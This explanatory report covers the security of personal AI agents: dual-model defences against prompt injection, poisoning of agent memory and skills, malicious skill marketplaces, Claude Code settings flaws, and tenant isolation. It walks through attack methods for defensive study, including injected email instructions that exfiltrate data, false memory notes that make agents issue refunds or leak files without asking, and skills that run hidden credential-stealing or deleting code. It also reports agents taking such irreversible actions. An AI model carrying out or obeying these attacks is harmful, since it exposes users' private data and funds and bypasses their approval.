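Labels are much less useful if the model that plans the agent's actions reads everything. Once a stranger's email is in its context, every later decision counts as untrusted. CaMeL, a 2025 design, avoids this by using two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Suppose the purchasing officer asks the agent to send her manager a summary of a supplier's latest offer.

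1. A planning model sees her request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the offer, gets a summary and sends the summary to the manager.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it in a variable. The planning model never sees the text.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the security policy before every tool call.

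If the email contains an instruction to forward last year's contracts, only the second model reads it, and that model cannot forward anything. It could still write a false summary, so the manager might get the wrong price.

The planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data, which is difficult if the next step depends on what the email says. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. Its planning model can open a variable if it has to, but its context then counts as untrusted, which restricts what the agent can do afterwards. The planning model can also ask the second model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting, because a yes or no gives an attacker very little room for an instruction.

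Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, with attackers' instructions hidden in some of the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues, however, put the loss of usefulness from this family of defences at up to 30%. Later systems have also been secure in tests, but their loss of usefulness varies widely.

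| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 152, then 0 | Completed about 52% instead of 82% |
| PRUDENTIA, with four OpenAI models | WASP (browsing) | 15–61%, then 0% | Completed as many or more |
| CaMeL for computer use, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld (desktop programs) | Injected actions impossible by design, but other attacks worked | Solved 28% of the tasks that Claude could solve unprotected, or 57% with five attempts |
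| CaMeL in each of several agents, with five models | MultiAgentDojo | 12.9%, then 0.2% | Completed 21.6 points fewer on another test, AssetOpsBench |
| Multi-CaMeL, with the same models | MultiAgentDojo | 12.9%, then 0.0% | Lost another 3.2 points on AssetOpsBench |

PRUDENTIA is Kolluri and colleagues' extension of FIDES. Its result on WASP looks better than it is, because the agent can do the test's only two ordinary tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, without reading any untrusted text.

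The average of 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time, and none of 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. CaMeL still lowered performance on AssetOpsBench by 13.4 percentage points for these two models, but going without it would be risky because MultiAgentDojo uses a fixed collection of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt have found a way past every leading model in a large test, and Kolluri and colleagues cite work in which such attackers defeated a combination of two trained defences every time. A stolen tax return can't be recovered, so an owner may reasonably accept some failed tasks to avoid even a small chance of theft.

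#### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A second agent searched the database, a third sent messages, and all three used CaMeL. An instruction in the database said to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, with that instruction inside it, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the request as coming from a trusted user and added the email to the outside address to its program. Anthropic warns about this failure with sub-agents. Multi-CaMeL prevents it by sending instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output.

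An agent that clicks through desktop programs is harder to protect, because the planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote a plan with a branch for each situation that might arise. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo. An attacker can't add an action to such a plan but may be able to influence which branch the agent takes. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step to find and click any cookie notice, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Reader labels help little here, because a click at a given point on the screen could do almost anything.

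In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and colleagues (2026) object more generally that a guarantee of this kind holds only where the system tracks the data, and developers often loosen the tracking to keep the agent usable. For example, the purchasing officer's agent may run a script that reads her tax return and a supplier's invoice and writes a new file. If the system has access only to the finished file, it can't determine which of the two the contents came from. To be safe, it would have to assume that every output of the sandbox contains everything in it, so the agent could send almost nothing. This assumption would be much less restrictive if each job ran in a new sandbox with only the files it needs.

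Labels also have to persist from one request to the next. *SPA* (2026) keeps them attached to stored results, so the planning model can use a result later without reading its contents. That would close the gap in the Rule of Two, because a supplier's document would still count as untrusted a month after a reading session saved it.

### Does a useful assistant need the whole trifecta?

One objection is that people want a personal agent because it combines all three abilities. An assistant that can't read new suppliers' mail, look up old prices and reply is of little use. Meta concedes that its rule doesn't suit some popular uses well, such as an agent that works in the background, where a request for approval would interrupt its owner or go unanswered.

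The purchasing officer needs all three in the course of a day, but she seldom needs a stranger's text to determine where her private data goes. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the planning model has to see the data before it can choose the next step. It didn't have to in 95% of the office tasks, which cover mail, calendars and files, though about half of these needed the second model to process some text, such as by summarising it. In banking and Slack, the planning model had to see the data in more than 40% of tasks. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is what an attacker would want the agent to do.

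Real requests are probably vaguer than the benchmark's. If the officer asks her agent to deal with her inbox, every next step depends on what strangers have written. The agent then has to do less or ask her, and Kolluri and colleagues measured how often it would have to ask. They counted the approvals needed across all the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
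|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Asks only when labels don't permit the action | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59% |

Labels let an agent act more independently than one that asks before every important action. They compare less favourably with an agent that never asks, but an owner who chooses that agent accepts the risk of data theft. PRUDENTIA does better than FIDES mainly because its planning model is given the rules and can look for a way to do the task within them.

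PRUDENTIA can also ask the owner to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, she can approve the email once instead of answering ten questions. This saves effort but makes a mistake more harmful, because a malicious email that she vouches for can direct every later action that requires a trusted context. People already approve nearly every prompt they see. Letting her vouch for specific jobs on the list would be safer than having her vouch for the whole email.

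*APPA* (2026) shows that a protected agent can still be useful in business tasks. The agent's task success rate ranged from 64% to 91%. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, so the true success rate of similar attacks is probably below about 0.3%. The paper also argues that broad lists of permitted actions and mandatory approvals make agents less useful and tire their owners, which is a reason to ask the owner only when labels can't decide.

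Labels don't prevent an agent's own mistakes. Ying and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that deleted its owner's entire inbox after the program shortened a long conversation and dropped the instruction not to delete any email. No attacker was involved, and no data went to anyone who shouldn't have it. A rule outside the model forbidding deletion would have prevented this while still letting the agent read and sort the mail.

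Some of the officer's work requires her to give private information to a stranger. For example, when she negotiates with a new supplier, she may want to say what the firm paid last year. No label can determine whether that is a good idea. The agent can draft the reply and show her the recipient's address and each fact it took from her private files, and she can decide whether to send it.

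## How can a personal agent's memory and skills be protected?

The purchasing officer may check an email before her agent sends it, but she is much less likely to check the agent's own notes. Suppose a supplier's email contains a hidden statement that she always sends copies of price comparisons to an outside auditor. The effect normally ends with the conversation if the agent only reads the statement. But if it also saves the statement as one of her preferences, the harness will put it into the prompt again next week, even if she has deleted the email.

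Anthropic warns that injections can survive in saved memories, instruction files, shared folders and the stored state of scheduled agents, all of which an agent reloads when it starts. A poisoned scheduled task can do harm without a request from the owner, because it starts the agent by itself. Lasting injections matter less for a shop's support agent, which can forget each conversation after a few minutes.

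Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) treats lasting memory as a fourth capability that makes the lethal trifecta worse. An attacker could send an instruction in several harmless-looking pieces that the agent puts together weeks later. The company, which sells security products, describes this attack but doesn't demonstrate it. Ying and colleagues describe a simpler attack, in which a conversation leads OpenClaw to save a rule to run a certain script whenever it encounters a certain domain.

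### Capability, identity and knowledge

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after an attacker has changed an agent's lasting state. They divided that state into three kinds and showed how an attacker could use each.

| Kind of state | OpenClaw files | Contents | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The skills folder | Instructions and scripts | A skill for looking up internet addresses also deletes the agent's workspace |
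| Identity | SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, AGENTS.md | The agent's character and rules, and the owner's profile | A false backup address in the profile makes the agent upload login keys there |
| Knowledge | MEMORY.md | Facts, preferences and habits | A false habit makes the agent refund customers without asking |

The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini and connected it to Gmail, the computer's files and, in test mode, the payment service Stripe. They wrote 12 scenarios. In six, the agent would leak private data, such as a passport scan or a medical record. In the other six, it would do something hard to undo, such as cancelling subscriptions or permanently deleting email.

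Most attacks took two sessions. In the first, the attacker planted something in the agent's state, and in the second, an ordinary-sounding request triggered it. For example, the attacker had the agent record a false habit of issuing refunds, and a later message asked for "the usual refund pass". The agent asked for confirmation before refunding a batch of payments when its state didn't include the false habit, but issued the refunds without asking when it did.

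Each model faced 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and the researchers repeated everything five times. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking first.

| Model | No poisoning | Capability poisoned | Identity poisoned | Knowledge poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
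| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 68.3% | 64.3% | 74.4% |

Opus 4.6 resisted attacks best, but poisoning any one kind of state still more than tripled the rate at which they succeeded. It also seemed to give more weight to its memory file than to the conversation. It acted on a false note in the file 80% of the time, compared with 40% when the attacker made the claim earlier in the same conversation. The other three models also gave the file more weight, though for GPT-5.4 the difference was tiny.

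The averages for skills combine two kinds of attack with very different results. When the attacker put harmful instructions in a skill's text, Opus 4.6 obeyed 3.3% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 75%. When the attacker hid harmful code in a script, both models ran it every time. GPT-5.4 sometimes read a script first and refused, but it still ran 77% of the harmful ones. A better model therefore helps much more against bad instructions than against bad code, because the agent usually runs a skill's code without reading it.

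The study doesn't show how often a supplier's email would plant a false note. The researchers sent their prompts through Telegram, a messaging app that owners use to talk to OpenClaw, so the agent may well have treated them as the owner's requests. They also tested only one agent program and 12 scenarios of their own design. Repeating each case five times makes the rates more precise but adds no new situations. The paper dates from April 2026, and newer models may resist such attacks better.

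However, the researchers didn't test attacks that combine several kinds of poisoning, which real attackers could use. They also counted every request for confirmation as a successful defence, although real owners approve most of the requests they see.

### The defences they tried

The researchers tested three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model that poisoning affected most. The first added safety facts to the memory file, for example that refunds are irreversible. The second added principles to the agent's rules, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. The third was GuardianClaw, a skill that gives the agent a checklist to go through before any action with real consequences.

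| Defence | No poisoning | Capability poisoned | Identity poisoned | Knowledge poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3% | 76.9% | 36.2% | 35.8% |
| Principles in the rules | 13.3% | 75.4% | 49.2% | 55.0% |
| GuardianClaw, installed only | 16.7% | 83.1% | 76.2% | 71.7% |
| GuardianClaw, loaded at the start | 1.7% | 63.8% | 9.2% | 17.5% |

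GuardianClaw worked well against false notes and false contacts, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they just installed it, the agent didn't open it by itself, even before sensitive actions. An owner who installs a security skill and assumes it is working may have very little protection.

The good results may also depend on the wording of the attacks. The agent's checklist includes a warning about phrases such as "the usual", which the refund attack used. An attacker who knew the checklist could choose other words.

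A fourth defence, file protection, told the agent to show the owner any change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. The share of malicious changes that reached the files fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, a reduction of about 94%, although the paper's abstract gives 97%. But the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence almost stops the agent from learning, because the models can't tell good updates from bad ones.

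That conclusion is probably too pessimistic. The agent was supposed to wait for approval, so a legitimate change that was still waiting seems to have counted as blocked. In real use the owner could approve it. Reviewing changes would take her time, though, and she might approve a malicious one along with the others.

### Malicious skills in the marketplace

A skill is a bundle of instructions, and often code, that an owner installs to extend what an agent can do. OpenClaw's users share skills on a public marketplace called ClawHub. An attacker can publish a skill there for owners to install, which avoids having to trick the agent into changing its own files.

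The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. These skills had professional-looking documentation that listed "prerequisites". On Windows, the prerequisite was to download a helper program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac, it was to run a command that fetched a program for stealing passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Seventeen of the skills claimed to connect to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services, so the purchasing officer might have wanted one.

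Other attackers hid the harm better. Two skills for searching a betting market worked as advertised but also gave the attacker control of the computer during an ordinary search. A weather skill read the agent's configuration file, which can contain passwords and keys, and sent it to an outside website.

Reports disagree widely about how common malicious skills are, partly because they repeat numbers that measure different things. Snyk (2026), another security company, announced 1,467 "malicious payloads" in its headline. But according to AI Productivity, 1,467 of the 3,984 skills had a security flaw of any severity, and only 534 had a critical one. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), counts 76 confirmed malicious payloads. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, the survey by Wang, Ba and colleagues, cites Cisco's finding that 26% of about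 31,000 skills had a vulnerability, but a vulnerability may be an unintentional mistake.

The largest count comes from OpenClaw and NVIDIA. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) examined 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May 2026. ClawHub's automated review had labelled 206 of them malicious and 37.8% suspicious. The "suspicious" label means that someone should look at the skill before trusting it, for instance because it requests access it doesn't explain.

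| Count | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1–2 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984, from two marketplaces | 76 confirmed payloads | 1.9% |
| Koi, updated | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| ClawHub's own review | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

ClawHub had removed many malicious skills by May, but the fall from 11.9% to 0.3% doesn't reliably measure how much safer it became. The last row relies on an AI model's verdicts, and Koc and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how common malicious skills are. The shares also don't measure an owner's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on how often people download each one. One attacker can raise the share a lot by uploading hundreds of near-identical skills that hardly anyone installs.

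### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub first responded by giving users a way to report skills, which Secure Blink dates to 2–3 February. Within about a week, it had also begun scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). As OpenClaw describes the process, ClawHub packs each skill into one file and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. VirusTotal checks the fingerprint against its records, and an AI model examines what the skill's code and instructions do. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks the download. It rescans every active skill daily.

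OpenClaw concedes that scans won't catch every threat, especially harmful instructions written in ordinary language. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May that the scans hadn't blocked. Two used the same fake prerequisites as the February campaign. One had 22 megabytes of padding after its malicious command, because many scanners skip very large files. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with screening.

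Using more scanners should help, because they detect different things. ClawHub's review draws on VirusTotal, which looks for risky patterns in code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses a skill's instructions and the access it requests. Of the skills flagged by at least one of these scanners, 81.9% were flagged by only one. SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 malicious skills, but that probably understates its ability, since it had no result for the other 192.

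### Signed and pinned skills

A digital signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since. Koc and colleagues describe signing as a proposal that ClawHub had not yet implemented. Pinning means the agent accepts only one exact version of a skill, which it can recognise by its hash. If an attacker takes over an honest publisher's account and releases a malicious update, agents pinned to the old version won't install it. They won't receive security fixes automatically either, so somebody has to check each update and change the pin.

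Signing and pinning don't show that a skill is safe. The attackers in Koi's audit could have signed their own skills, and pinning one would have preserved the malicious version. Anthropic similarly says that checking an outside tool's signature, version and source code can reveal malicious code, but a tool without malicious code may still bring an attacker's text into the prompt.

A pinned skill can also change its behaviour by fetching new material when it runs. Unit 42 found a skill called money-radar that gave financial advice. Before every answer, it downloaded a list of products from its publisher's website, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without editing the skill. A pinned skill therefore also needs a limit on where it may connect.

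Scripts also need limits on which files they can reach. If the skill for looking up internet addresses had run in a sandbox containing only its own folder, its hidden command couldn't have deleted the agent's workspace. Someone who doesn't know a skill's author can first test it in a sandbox with invented data, although a script could be written to do harm only when it finds real data.

Koi recommends checking skills with Clawdex, its own skill. A later scan by Koi found fake security scanners among the malicious skills on ClawHub, so an owner looking for protection may install a malicious skill instead. The harness would be a safer place to check a skill's hash and origin before installation than another skill.

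### Settings that ran before the user agreed

A project folder can come with its own state. Claude Code used to run a folder's hooks before asking whether the user trusted the folder, which was one of several flaws of this kind.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, showed that attackers could also use a project's MCP settings to run commands, and its environment variables to steal the key for paid access to Claude. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*, a setting in the project folder made Claude Code send its requests to the attacker's server instead of Anthropic's, and each request included the key. Check Point, which employs Donenfeld and Vanunu, adds that one stolen key could let the attacker read, change or delete files that a whole team shared.

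Anthropic fixed these flaws between September 2025 and January 2026, according to BeyondMachines, but related ones kept appearing:

- Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two more ways to run code before the user agreed. One used Claude Code's project settings and the other used those of Git.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an advisory from March, describes a folder whose settings turned off permission checks. Claude Code read them before deciding whether to ask about trust, and then didn't ask.
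- NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), from May, describes a folder that pointed to another one the user already trusted. Claude Code then ran the new folder's hooks without asking.

In each case, the program used information from the folder before confirming that the folder was trustworthy. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet.

Even when an agent asks for permission first, the user may not get enough information to decide. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) reports that Claude Code and three other coding agents start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user agrees to trust the folder. Claude Code used to mention those servers when it asked and let the user decline them, but a later version dropped the warning. A developer who only wants to read a colleague's code could therefore start an attacker's program with one keypress. Asking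 about each program separately would be clearer but would mean more prompts.

### Keeping false notes out of memory

The first defence is to record where each note came from. Palo Alto Networks criticises OpenClaw for storing web pages, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date. A provenance label would mark the note about the auditor as coming from a supplier's email. The agent could still use the note to answer a question about that supplier, but the harness wouldn't let the agent use it to choose who receives a file.

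The harness has to attach the label, because a model that follows an injected instruction might describe the note as the officer's own wish. The label also has to carry over when the agent summarises or combines notes, as in information-flow control. Labels wouldn't catch text that arrives as the owner's own message, which may be how the Telegram prompts in Wang and colleagues' study arrived.

NVIDIA's rule that only the user may change an agent's configuration files also suits identity files and skills, because they seldom need to change. A written instruction to the agent isn't enough to protect them. The study's only file protection was a paragraph in the agent's rules, and Sonnet 4.5 still made 16.8% of the malicious changes. Anthropic also warns about symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file elsewhere. If a program checks a path before following the link, the agent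 could use a link in a permitted folder to reach a file it isn't allowed to touch.

When the agent does need to write notes, the owner can review only the risky ones. A note that the officer likes short summaries could go straight into memory, while one that contains an email address, a bank account, a website or a standing instruction could wait for her approval. She would then see the claim about the auditor beside its source, and would probably know that no such auditor exists. She might miss the claim if she had to approve every note.

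Separate memory stores limit how far a mistake can spread. If the agent keeps its notes on suppliers apart from its user's travel plans and tax records, a false note from a supplier can't affect her tax return. But the agent also makes fewer connections between parts of her life, and she might have found some of those connections useful. A small common store for harmless preferences, such as her working hours, would recover part of that benefit.

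Anthropic expects that developers will increasingly use classifiers to check an agent's saved state when a session starts. A classifier might well notice a note that tells the agent to run an unknown script. It would have more trouble with a note that tells the agent to send copies to an auditor, because many people do have copies sent to one.

### One false memory from entry to removal

Suppose the officer's agent has none of these defences and runs in a new sandbox every day.

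1. On Monday, the agent reads the supplier's email and saves a note that she copies price comparisons to the auditor. The harness stores it in a memory folder outside the sandbox.
2. On Monday night, the system deletes the sandbox and everything in it.
3. On Tuesday, the system builds a new sandbox from a clean copy and connects the same memory folder. The harness loads the note into the prompt.
4. On Thursday, she asks for the usual price comparison. The agent prepares it and sends it to her and to the attacker.
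5. On Friday, she notices an unfamiliar address in her sent mail.

Replacing the sandbox didn't remove the note, because the note was in the memory folder, which every new sandbox needs. It would have removed a malicious program that the attacker had installed in the sandbox itself. A stronger virtual machine would have made no difference. Making the memory folder read-only on Tuesday would have prevented new notes, but the agent would still have read the false note already there.

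To remove the note, the officer or an administrator could do the following.

1. Pause the agent and its scheduled tasks, so that it can't send more comparisons or copy the note elsewhere.
2. Find out when the agent saved the note and what it was reading at the time.
3. Keep a copy of the current state for the investigation, then restore Sunday's snapshot of the memory, identity files, skills and scheduled tasks. Restoring the memory alone might leave a weekly task that still sends the comparison to the attacker.
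4. Add back the legitimate changes from the past week after checking them.
5. Put the supplier's email where the agent can't read it, or the agent may save the same note again.
6. Start a new sandbox with the repaired state and ask for a draft of the usual comparison, to see whom the agent would send it to.

Deleting a malicious skill may not be enough. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills that set up a scheduled task on the computer, which kept contacting the attacker's server after the owner had removed the skill. A snapshot of the agent's own files wouldn't include that task, so the owner would have to look for it separately or rebuild the whole machine.

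Snapshots also have to go back to before the false note was written. If the firm keeps one for each of the past 14 days and the officer notices the address after 20 days, every snapshot contains the false note. A log of individual changes lets her delete one old note without losing the rest, but the agent may have used that note to write others since. If each note lists its sources, she can search for notes that came from the supplier's email. Otherwise someone has to read every note written since that Monday, and a false preference can look just like a real one.

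## How can one organisation host a separate agent for every user?

If the firm gives each of its 1,000 employees a separate agent, a false note in the memory of the purchasing officer's agent can't reach the payroll officer's agent. But the firm will probably run many of these agents on each physical machine, let the same administrators manage them and send their prompts to the same model server. It will also start them from one image, a packaged copy of a program from which a host can start any number of containers. The employees are therefore still tenants of one system, and the firm still has to isolate them from one another.

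### OpenClaw Fleet

Fleet is an experimental OpenClaw tool that creates and manages cells, the complete gateways that OpenClaw recommends running for separate tenants. OpenClaw lists what each cell gets by default:

| Part | Fleet's default | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| State | A separate folder on the host | One tenant's agent opening another's files or history |
| Saved logins | Encryption keys in a second folder | Someone with a copy of the first folder reading the logins |
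| Network | A private network for each cell | Direct connections from one cell to another |
| Entry point | A port that only the host can reach | Strangers connecting from the internet |
| Resources | At most 2 GB of memory, 2 processors and 512 processes | One runaway agent slowing down the rest |
| Privileges | None of Linux's special administrator powers | Common ways of escaping from a container |

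Fleet doesn't route messages, so each cell needs its own accounts on Slack or Telegram. A firm with 1,000 employees would have to set up 1,000 bots for them to reach their agents through Slack. A shared bot would be easier to manage, but a bug in the program that routed its messages could deliver a payroll officer's question to an intern's agent. OpenClaw leaves out such a router because it would need its own rules for identity and authorisation.

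Fleet also manages only one host. If every cell used its full 2 GB, a server with 512 GB of memory could hold roughly 250 cells, so the firm would need four servers, each with its own copy of Fleet. The 2 GB default may be too low, though. *Kiloclaw*, a customer story from the hosting company Fly.io, describes a service that runs thousands of OpenClaw instances and raised the memory for each from 3 GB to 4 GB because newer versions needed more at startup.

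The host's administrators can open a cell's files, replace its software, or read its access token with an ordinary Docker command. Fleet isn't designed to prevent this. That may be acceptable inside one firm, whose IT department often has similar access already, but two competing companies shouldn't accept it.

A cell can also connect to any outside address by default. If a malicious email hijacks the payroll officer's agent, the agent can upload the salary file to the attacker, because the private network only separates cells from one another. The agent may also be able to reach office servers that an outsider can't. With Podman, an alternative to Docker, Fleet can block all outgoing traffic, but this would normally also cut the agent off from its mail and from hosted models, so the firm still has to add its own controls on outgoing traffic. With Docker, the administrator has to write firewall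 rules on the host.

Fleet protects the purchasing officer's colleagues from her agent, but it does much less to protect her logins from scripts that her agent runs. The cell contains the gateway and its credentials, and OpenClaw's sandbox for commands is off by default. The usual Docker sandbox probably wouldn't work inside a cell, because Fleet gives cells no access to Docker's controls, which a program could use to take over the host. The administrator would have to use another kind of sandbox, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell.

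### Three levels of isolation

OpenClaw describes three levels of isolation for hosting tenants:

| Level | What separates the tenants | When OpenClaw recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened container | Fleet's default settings, on a common kernel | Tenants trust the operator and the host |
| Stronger container or virtual machine | gVisor, Kata Containers (which run each container in a small virtual machine) or microVMs | The work carries more risk |
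| Separate machines | Separate virtual machines or physical hosts, each with its own administration | Tenants are hostile, or don't trust the same operator |

Fleet sets up only the hardened containers. Its option for choosing Docker or Podman doesn't select gVisor or a virtual machine, so an administrator who wants either has to configure it separately. None of the levels protects people who share one gateway from each other.

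The United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* describes a working system built on containers. The university gives each of its 300 to 400 registered users a workspace with its own storage and secrets, on five to seven shared servers. The system adds two protections that Fleet doesn't provide by default: workspaces can contact only approved services, and the platform restores a workspace's security settings if anything changes them. The university also runs 93 automated tests to check that users stay separate. It considers the system suitable for employees on trusted infrastructure and recommends stronger isolation for strangers on the public internet.

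The service described in *Kiloclaw* gives each customer a virtual machine. In February 2026 the service commissioned an independent assessment, which included 35 tests of tenant isolation and 8 live attempts to reach another customer over the network. The assessors found no way for one customer to reach another. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only the routes the assessors thought of, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

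For the firm of 1,000, virtual machines seem better than Fleet's default, even if all the employees trust the host and one another, because a stranger who emails an employee may be able to run code in her cell. The employees therefore need similar protection from their neighbours to *Kiloclaw*'s customers.

### NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace

NVIDIA reaches the same conclusion in Secure Agent Workspace, its design for companies. *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* argues that running code is an agent's main ability, even when the agent only summarises email, and that code which escapes from a container can reach other agents on the same kernel. Each user therefore gets a separate virtual machine. Several virtual machines can share one physical server, with the hypervisor keeping them apart, but a company with stricter requirements can give a user a whole server.

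The machine lasts for weeks and holds the agent's files and memory. NVIDIA's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* adds two kinds of temporary sandbox for riskier work:

| Lifetime | Where the work runs | How the purchasing officer might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | The virtual machine itself | An assistant that follows her suppliers |
| Minutes or hours | An OpenShell sandbox inside the machine | Drafting one contract |
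| One command | A temporary container, discarded after the tool call | Running a supplier's spreadsheet macro |

Discarding the container should remove anything a malicious macro installed, but not a false note that the agent has saved in the virtual machine.

In NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture*, the agent's control loop runs inside the virtual machine, which exposes it to an attacker who takes over the machine. Passwords and keys stay outside, where a proxy adds them to requests as they leave. NVIDIA may later offer a version that also moves the loop outside.

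The user, the workspace and the agent each have their own identity, and each call uses a short-lived credential that identifies all three. The log can therefore record which machine an agent used and whom it acted for.

#### Corporate and public profiles

NVIDIA offers the machine in two profiles, each of which removes one part of the lethal trifecta. In the corporate profile, an agent can use internal services but can contact only approved destinations, and a person reviews what it writes to other systems. In the public profile, it can browse widely but has no access to the company network or private data.

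The purchasing officer would need both profiles. An agent in the public profile could look for new suppliers, and an agent in the corporate profile could compare their offers with old invoices. Someone then has to transfer the results from the public profile to the corporate one, and a short form with fixed fields would be safer than a copied web page.

The corporate profile also depends on what the company approves. If that includes a mail service, only the human review stops a hijacked agent from emailing the salary file outside the company. To keep reviewers attentive, the company should reserve this review for messages that go to new recipients or carry private attachments. NVIDIA acknowledges that neither profile prevents an agent from deleting data or making things up.

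In the corporate profile, all traffic between an agent and the company network passes through one access broker, which connects to the network through a pair of gateway servers. The firm can therefore record connections in one place and cut off an agent within seconds. But if an attacker finds a way around the broker, the design's other guarantees no longer hold, and if the broker fails, every agent loses access to the company network at once.

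### When a team can share an agent

The firm can also let several users share an agent. Five buyers who deal with the same suppliers, for example, may want one agent with one memory. Earlier in 2026, OpenClaw described its security model as one for a personal assistant with a single user, although it already accepted an agent shared by one company team. It now treats a team whose members trust each other and a single operator equally.

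The software changed over the same months. On 18 February, OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) recorded a medium-severity vulnerability that let agents reach more conversations than some operators of shared agents had intended. By 27 August, OpenClaw's development version included roles that limit what each team member can do. In September, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* warned that agents could now read other users' conversations on the same gateway unless the operator had restricted this. The default now allowed access similar to that reported as a vulnerability in February.

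The new default fits OpenClaw's trust model, but it could surprise a team that set up several agents in the spring and assumed they were separate. Such a change poses less risk to an employee with her own cell, because the other conversations on her gateway are also hers.

Roles make a shared agent easier to manage but don't isolate its users. OpenClaw's *Team setup* shows how to create a guest role whose members can only view other people's sessions and must run their own in a sandbox. These guests can still read every shared session, including tool output. If the agent opened a salary file for a manager in a shared session, a guest could read the salaries. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, the person who started a session can also make it public, and anyone with the address can then read its past and future messages.

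A team can safely share an agent if the firm would let every member see everything the agent can open and do everything it can do. The five buyers could safely share one that has access to a common purchasing mailbox and the supplier contracts. This would no longer be safe if one of them connected her own mailbox, or if an intern who wasn't allowed to see the contracts joined the team.

OpenClaw suggests several agents on one gateway for projects that must not share memory or files. With the new default, this works only if the administrator also restricts which conversations each agent can read. People who don't trust one another still need separate gateways.

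The buyers could also combine the two designs. Each would keep a personal agent for her own mail, and the team would have another agent with its own accounts. OpenClaw lets a user share chosen conversations from a personal gateway with a team's gateway, so a buyer could show her colleagues a negotiation without letting them control her agent.

### Households and group chats

OpenClaw also promotes shared use at home. In one of its examples, an agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and passes on anything important. In another, a man's brother asks which iPad he bought for their father, and the man has his agent find the receipt and reply. This is fairly safe because the agent takes the request from its owner, not from his brother.

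Family members may trust each other in some ways and not in others. Parents may be sure that their teenage son would never steal from them but still not want him to read their medical mail or order things with their card. A household agent should therefore have access only to what everyone at home may use, such as the family calendar and the shopping list. The parents can keep their own mail on separate gateways.

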